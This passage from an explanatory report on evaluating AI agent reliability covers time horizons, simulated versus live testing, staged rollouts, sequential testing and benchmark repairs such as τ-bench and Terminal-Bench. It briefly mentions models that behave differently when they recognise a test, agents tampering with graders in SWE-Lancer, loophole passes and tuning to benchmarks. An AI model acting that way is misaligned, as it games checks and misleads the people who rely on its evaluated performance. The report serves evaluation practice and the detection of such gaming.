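METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, uses a much lower success rate of 50%. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent runs, and agents that succeed are usually much faster than human experts.

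A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a lot. For GPT-5, the horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out. METR fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

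p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.81. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. A model with a 27-hour horizon and the same b would have a 99% horizon of just under six minutes.

These 99% figures only illustrate the size of the gap, because METR's data is insufficient to establish them. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend, but an airline still can't infer from a long time horizon that an agent will handle a two-minute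 booking change safely, especially since METR's tasks are mainly about software.

### Whether simulated results predict results in use

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing models on a company's own tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal scores at the top of Epoch's benchmark index but were 17 points apart on the work tasks. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

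Few studies compare a company's simulated tests with what happened after release. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) does so for four deployed versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at the Brazilian bank Nubank. The same LLM judge scored 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each version on five criteria. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two.

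The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. That is encouraging, but with only four versions, two unrelated sets of scores would correlate at least that strongly about 13% of the time. The simulation was better at ranking versions than at predicting failure rates; the worst version had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers. The same judge scored both sets, so if it missed a type of failure in both, the correlation wouldn't be lower as a result.

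A simpler simulator used one language model to play the customer and another to play the tools, without the main simulator's scenario planning or checks for consistency between tool calls. It did much worse and ranked the best version of the agent last, so an airline that relied on it might have kept a worse agent.

Nubank then used the main simulator to develop a successor that handled more kinds of card requests. Alcobaça and colleagues measured how often each version unnecessarily transferred a customer to a human. The first version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions meant to improve it raised the rate to between 28.8% and 34.0%, and a fifth version lowered it to 16.0%. In a live A/B test against the older card delivery agent, the new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points and a customer satisfaction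 score by 36.7 points.

The A/B test shows that the new agent was better than the old one, but not that the simulation results were accurate for the rejected versions, because Alcobaça and colleagues report no live results for those. Customers may have liked one of them. To find out, a company would have to release some rejected versions to a few customers, which is reasonable only if the agent's mistakes are harmless.

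A second test at Nubank shows how simulation can reveal a weakness before release. The bank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 combinations of model and settings, then chose Qwen3.5-122B to replace GPT-5.2. Qwen left fewer conversations incomplete, but it failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The developers reduced these failures by revising the prompt. In the live test afterward, the share of customers who didn't need a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

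The Keeta study suggests that what testers measure in simulation matters a lot. Jiang and colleagues retrained their own model five times and compared it with GPT-5.4, which it was meant to replace.

| | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases passed | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Confirmed failures on inspection of the same runs | 6.42% | 1.97% |
| Live customer satisfaction, compared with GPT-5.4 | 4.6 points lower | 1.7 points higher |

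The pass rate hardly moved while satisfaction improved by more than six points. Inspecting the trajectories made the improvement much clearer. GPT-5.4 passed more simulated cases than the last version (about 97%, judging from the published combined scores), but it had more than twice the rate of confirmed failures, and customers were no happier with it. If the goal is customer satisfaction, a release rule based only on the pass rate would have favored the wrong model. However, the six versions were released one after another, so other changes over the same period could also have affected satisfaction.

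Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which can make simulated results a poor guide to real use.

### Staged rollout and drift

Even a good simulation leaves out part of the real system. Nubank's simulator replaces any tool that changes data, so it can't test how the bank's servers respond, how slow they are, or what lasting effects the agent has on them. A *staged rollout* limits the damage from problems the simulation misses by first sending the new version a small share of live requests. At Keeta, a new version needs a simulation and inspection score at least as good as the deployed version's, then a successful live comparison, and finally a person's approval.

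How long each stage should last depends on the failures the airline wants to catch. Suppose one in 1,000 changes causes a severe violation. If the airline sends 1% of its 10,000 daily changes to the new version, it needs about 30 days for a 95% chance of at least one violation. At 10%, it needs three days. Both rollouts would produce three violations on average, so the slower one helps mainly if the airline takes a while to notice them. If a complaint takes two days to arrive, the new version handles another 200 changes in that time at 1%, compared with 2,000 at 10%.

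An agent can get worse after release even if the company changes nothing. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the model's provider has updated the model without notice. Running the regression set every night would catch a drop that large and help locate the cause. If the nightly score falls, the model or something else in the agent has probably changed. If the score holds steady while complaints rise, passengers may be asking for things that the tests don't cover.

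Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking the overall pass rate over time, so that normal variation doesn't halt development. That works for small fluctuations across many tasks. But if one of the airline's 100 tasks starts failing on every run, the overall rate falls by only a point, so the airline should also track each task. Anthropic also recommends reading a sample of live trajectories every week, since customers rarely explain what went wrong.

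### What repeated runs cost

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per task. Each check of 50 tasks would then take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Simple agents are much cheaper to test. Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs and cost $227, about three cents per run. The 4,000 runs in the airline's release rule would cost $120 at that price and $40,000 at $10 per run.

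Staff time can matter as much as computing time. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. The runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

One way to save runs is to stop as soon as the result is clear. Bhardwaj adapts the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent still succeeds 95% of the time or that it has fallen to 80%. After each run, the tester updates the ratio

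L = probability of the results at 80% / probability of the results at 95%

The likelihood ratio, L, starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and each failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4. To limit false alarms to about 5% and missed drops to about 10%, the tester reports a drop if L reaches 18 and clears the agent if L falls to 0.105. Three failures in a row are enough to report a drop, and 14 successes in a row are enough to clear the agent. If one run fails before the agent is cleared, clearing it takes 23 runs, including the failure. Until L reaches one of the limits, the result is inconclusive and testing continues.

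If an agent's true success rate is 95%, the sequential test would need about 21 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would need 38, so the sequential test reduces the number by almost half. Bhardwaj reports a reduction of 78% in experiments with three kinds of agents. The reduction depends on how far the agent's true success rate is from the two rates that the tester is comparing, and an agent whose rate falls between them may need more runs than usual.

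Some checks need no new runs. If the airline adds a rule that the agent must mention the fee before charging a card, it can apply a grader for that rule to trajectories it already has. Bhardwaj counts this as a saving of 100%, but old trajectories can't show how a new model will behave.

Testing single steps is less expensive than running whole tasks, but it reveals less. *OpenCUA* (2025) takes 100 recorded computer tasks and checks whether an agent would choose a correct action at each step. The results correlated strongly with those of benchmarks where agents carry out the whole task. However, a test like this can't show whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes, because each step starts from the recording. The airline could use single-step tests after every small change and save the full set of repeated runs for versions it intends to release.

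## What workshops, working groups and shared benchmarks contribute

An airline that builds its own tests will mostly test for failures it has already seen. Suppose booking agents change a stranger's reservation once in 10,000 sessions. An airline that has run 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of having seen this. If 30 companies with similar agents and 1,000 sessions each shared their incident reports, there would be a 95% chance that at least one had seen it, and the others could add a test for it.

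A team also has trouble finding its own misreadings. If the people who wrote the airline's tasks misunderstood the baggage rules, the answer key will contain the same mistake, and an outsider is more likely than they are to notice it. When two suppliers both advertise 95% reliability, the airline can't compare the two figures unless both suppliers used the same tasks and the same definition of success.

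Companies and researchers try to fill these gaps by meeting and by maintaining shared tests. So far, there is much better evidence of what the tests have achieved than of what the meetings have.

### Working groups and practitioner events

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, looks after open standards and software for agents, including the Model Context Protocol. Jordan Augé of Cisco chairs its Accuracy and Reliability Working Group, and Casper Nielsen of the software company Diagrid is co-chair. According to the foundation's *Working Groups* page, the group aims to define reliability, accuracy and consistency for agents and to work out how to manage failures and recovery. It also covers *service level agreements*, in which a supplier promises a minimum standard such as 99.9% uptime.

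An airline buying an agent could use such definitions. If the contract requires 99% of flight changes to succeed, the airline and the seller have to agree on who grades the changes, whether a second attempt counts, and whether a correct refusal is a success. The Agentic AI Foundation also maintains a glossary for all its working groups, which would be useful because papers use several names for a single run.

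The working group announced a two-hour virtual summit for 15 October 2026. The event's host site belongs to the MLOps Community, a network of people who run machine learning systems, which joined the foundation in May as its user community (Gilbert, 2026, *Welcome to AAIF*). The programme, Agentic AI Foundation's *Accuracy & Reliability of AI Agents*, listed speakers including Stephan Rabanser, first author of the Princeton reliability study, Sanjeev Suresh of Uber, Giulio Grassi of Cisco, Rahul Parundekar of A.I. Hero and Nikhil Simha of Zipline AI. It also listed talks on benchmarks, verification, failure analysis and lessons from deployment, and a discussion of what "reliable" means for an agent and what to do when tests don't reflect real behavior.

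A written record makes an event useful to people who weren't there. The foundation published *56 things we learned from MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru*, with notes on individual talks about tool design, identity and authorization.

In 2025 MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, co-hosted the Agentic Reliability Evaluation Summit, which 34 organizations attended. MLCommons (2025) asked them which evaluations they would need before approving the launch of an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. That December, its AI Risk and Reliability Working Group proposed a draft standard called the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder. To climb a level, a product has to meet reliability thresholds for a series of principles, such as staying within its set boundaries. The levels apply to specific tasks, so an agent that earned a high level for flight changes would have to earn it again for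 refunds.

The ladder is a prototype. Its value will depend partly on whether the thresholds are realistic, since showing that an agent fails even as rarely as 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Other events teach developers to test agents, often with the host's own product. At The AI Summit New York's *How to Build Trustworthy, High-Quality AI Agents with MLflow* (2025), an engineer from the data company Databricks offered to show participants how to replace "vibe checking" and hand-labeling outputs with automated evaluation in MLflow, which Databricks created. In Meetup's webinar *Evaluating AI Agent Reliability*, two employees of its competitor Snowflake discussed agents that return a final answer after taking faulty steps. The MLOps Community holds a weekly lunch for people interested in coding agents. At *Coding Agents Lunch & Learn Session 25*, Tanmay Sah and Dolly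 Sah were to discuss their papers on the costs of verifying an agent's changes and on undoing harmful ones.

These sessions may well help, but we can't tell from their announcements whether anyone's agent became more reliable. Organizers could ask participants three months later whether they now run a fixed set of test tasks before each release. Most teams in the *Measuring Agents in Production* case studies did not. Failure rates in production would be a better measure, but few companies would publish theirs. Companies that send staff to reliability workshops also probably take more care than average, so their low failure rates might not be due to the workshops.

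### Academic workshops and competitions

The audit that led to the repair of τ-bench is in a paper that the benchmark's README cites as a contribution to a workshop on agent memory at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. But the paper had been public since December 2025, and the repairs came out a month before the April conference, so the meeting itself didn't prompt them.

Competitions get many people to work on the same test. The AgentX–AgentBeats competition, which the research center Berkeley RDI ran from autumn 2025 to spring 2026, had a track based on τ²-bench. Barres, τ²-bench's lead author, organized and judged the track for Sierra. Competitors have a strong reason to look for weaknesses in a test, so organizers who read the winning trajectories may find shortcuts nobody had noticed.

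The winning score tends to overstate how good the winner is, though. Suppose 50 teams enter equally good agents, each with a 60% chance of passing any of 50 tasks, and the organizers run every task once. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the best of the 50 will typically score around 75%. The organizers could correct for this by running the leading agents again on new tasks before announcing a result.

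### How outsiders corrected τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found wrong answers in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They estimated that faults in the test limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. Sierra had carried these tasks over into τ²-bench unchanged. Cuadron and colleagues published corrected versions of both sets and, for the airline corrections, the rule that applied, the old answer, the new answer and their reasons.

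Anyone can check such a record against the policy. In one retail task, the answer key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. In one airline task, the customer wanted to use the gift card with the smallest balance first, but the key listed a charge to a different card.

The table shows average success rates over three runs, before and after the corrections.

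| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

The faulty tasks also distorted the test of a safeguard in the same paper. Before an agent changes anything, a second model describes the change in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the rules and shortens its history. With GPT-5, it raised the airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but only 3.1 points on the corrected ones. The gains were 4.7 and 8.2 points for Claude, and 14.0 and 19.7 for Qwen. Cuadron and colleagues write that the gains were consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but their figures for GPT-5 contradict this. A company using GPT-5 that relied on the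 original tasks would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the safeguard, which interrupts the user in about one turn out of six.

Sierra then revised its own tasks. *Τ-bench*, a wiki article that cites a Sierra post from February 2026, reports fixes to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. Some had answers that contradicted the policy, some required a payment method the customer didn't have, and some had loopholes that let an agent reach the right final state by an unintended route. When Sierra reran several models, their airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points. Retail scores changed less, ranging from a small decrease to a gain of about 5.5 points.

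The fixes came out with τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. Sierra credits Amazon's audit and *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code), several of them from Anthropic. The README gives a total of more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. The wiki article has only 53 tasks, so presumably the other fixes are in banking or some tasks needed more than one.

A higher score doesn't prove that a correction was right, because many of the fixes clarified instructions, which makes a task easier as well as fairer. Better evidence is that the old answers contradicted written rules. The repair was probably incomplete, since Kirgis and colleagues found faults in five airline tasks that had passed Amazon's audit.

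The airline test now has at least four versions: the original, Amazon's, Sierra's, and the 26 tasks that Princeton uses. Princeton labels its results as coming from the original or the reduced set, and in *τ-bench (airline, original)* it warns readers about the 24 faulty tasks. Without such labels, a reader could easily mistake GPT-5's gain on the corrected tasks for an improvement in the model. GPT-5's scores vary even on the original tasks. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* lists it at 48% and 30%, evidently in two different scaffolds.

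### Continuous repair in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, plans for repairs from the start. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine had stopped working properly because of changes on the internet. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that didn't match their graders, such as a task that asked for a query in one database language and tested for another.

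Many of the fixes started as reports from users. An audit by Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, contributed to 11 of the fixes. Most of the agents the developers retested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%. Some tasks that no agent had ever passed turned out to be possible.

Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench has 74 new tasks from more than 100 contributors and reviewers. Writing a task is a good exercise for developers learning to test agents, because it involves most of the steps in building a test environment. The contributor proposes a task, then builds the environment, a grader and an oracle that solves the task. Experts and language models review the work. The benchmark's developers also run a strong agent and an agent that tries to cheat, to check that the task is well defined.

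This process missed some problems, so version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks. It also removed eight: two because every recent model always passed them, two because models refused to do them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Each task now has an eight-hour time limit, so recent models rarely run out of time.

Frequent repairs to a benchmark make it hard to know which old results are still valid. Terminal-Bench therefore uses the three parts of its version number to show what testers have to do after a change.

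| Part that changes | What the developers changed | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, data, tools or the agent's computing resources | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Grade the saved results again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation or other details that don't affect results | Keep the results |

The airline could use the same system. If it raises its change fee from $60 to $75, it has to rerun the affected tasks. If it discovers that the grader wrongly rejected a Saturday flight landing at 5:30 pm, it only has to regrade the old runs.

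Terminal-Bench saves the files an agent produced and sends them to the grader in a separate container, which makes regrading possible. This setup also stops an agent from tampering with the grader, as agents could in SWE-Lancer.

### Shared software and open logs

Terminal-Bench runs on Harbor, a framework which its developers built and which other benchmarks can also use. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) packages 375 airline, retail, phone-support and banking tasks so that a tester can start them with a single command. Its developers also ran parity tests, which check that a repackaged benchmark gives the same results as the original. Without such tests, testers could mistake a packaging error for a weakness in the agent.

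Testers using shared software still make choices that affect the score. Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the τ-bench banking tasks and lets the tester choose how the agent searches the bank's documents. The default is a simple text search. Sierra found that models do better when they can explore the documents freely, for example through a command line, than when they use standard semantic search. Companies that report a banking score should therefore state the search method, along with the benchmark version, the user model and how they treat technical faults.

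The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the Princeton project behind the two GPT-5 scores of 48% and 30%, reproduces every result in its airline table itself and publishes the cost. On those tasks, o4-mini scored 56% for $11.36, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% for $180.49. But with a different scaffold, o4-mini scored 18% for $20.57, so its top score may not hold for an airline that uses another scaffold.

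HAL also lets anyone download encrypted logs of its runs. Encryption probably makes it less likely that the tasks and answers end up in training data. Hardy and colleagues could use HAL's results to study how much rankings depend on scaffolds, without paying to produce them again. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* also publishes results for each task from 31 test subjects. Researchers can use data like this to find tasks that every agent fails, which are good candidates for an audit.

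Shared infrastructure needs people to maintain it. The HAL team has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. An airline that wants to compare this year's models has to find results from another source or run the tests itself.

### Companies that correct the tests they take

Model makers help pay for many of these tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sponsored Terminal-Bench 3.0, and Princeton received computing credits from OpenAI and Google for its reliability study. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, sells customer service agents. All 14 listed chairs and co-chairs of the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups come from companies, many of which sell software for agents. The foundation has more than 300 members, and the newest include the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

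Companies have the failure cases and the money, so a working group without them would know much less about agents in use. But they may fix only the benchmark faults that hurt their own products. A company has good reason to complain when its model fails a task unfairly, and little reason to report an undeserved pass. If a test has five tasks that reject good work and five that accept bad work, complaints will probably lead to fixes for only the first five, which will raise scores and leave the test too lenient on balance.

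The published repairs suggest that developers can limit this problem. Sierra closed loopholes as well as correcting unfair failures, and Terminal-Bench's cheating agent looks for undeserved passes. Terminal-Bench also discusses each reported fault in public and decides whether it is real. In at least one case, the corrections didn't favor the interests of the company behind them. Amazon's audit moved Claude from first place to second on the airline tasks, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

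### Leaked answers and tuning to one test

Amazon could find the wrong answers in τ-bench because the tasks and answers were public, but this also means anyone who trains or configures an agent can use them. In December 2025, HAL removed all results for one τ-bench agent because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Terminal-Bench lets agents use the internet because they would have it in real work. It tells them not to look for solutions to the task. Its developers call this "surprisingly effective", but they still had to remove the two tasks with public solutions. An instruction can't help if a model saw the solution during training. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent most leaks, but then outsiders couldn't check the answers. A reasonable compromise is to publish most tasks and give a hidden set to a few auditors who don't make models.

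Developers can also tune an agent to a popular test without copying any answers. Sierra calls τ-bench the "de facto standard" and was describing it as a cornerstone of agent evaluation less than a year after its release. The best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20–30% during development to 75–80%. Terminal-Bench's co-creator Alex Shaw discussed this rise and the problem of "benchmaxxing", or optimizing a model for benchmark scores, in an interview with Snorkel AI, which sells training data and sponsors the benchmark.

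The newer tasks give some idea of how much of the progress was real. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, but the new tasks are meant to be harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that anyone had tuned a model to the old ones. The models' ranking is more informative. Of the six models with published scores on both versions, Fable 5 came first on both, while Grok 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Grok had led the next two models by less than a point on version 2.1, so chance could explain its fall. Tuning may have raised all the models' scores, but there is little sign that it changed their ranking much.

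Replacing easy tasks keeps a benchmark useful for comparing the best models but can make it less useful for testing reliability. Terminal-Bench removes a task once all the latest models pass it five times out of five, but five passes are only weak evidence that any one of those models is reliable. An airline should keep such tasks in its regression set because it needs to know whether its agent still fails an easy booking change once in 100 runs.

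Using several benchmarks makes it harder to tune an agent to all of them, and Hardy and colleagues found that it also makes rankings of models more reliable. A company's private tasks are even harder to tune to, but they don't get the outside scrutiny that τ-bench received. Two companies could check each other's answer keys under a confidentiality agreement. The experts working with Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 11 minutes to check each run, so at that rate checking one run of each of 50 tasks would take about nine hours.
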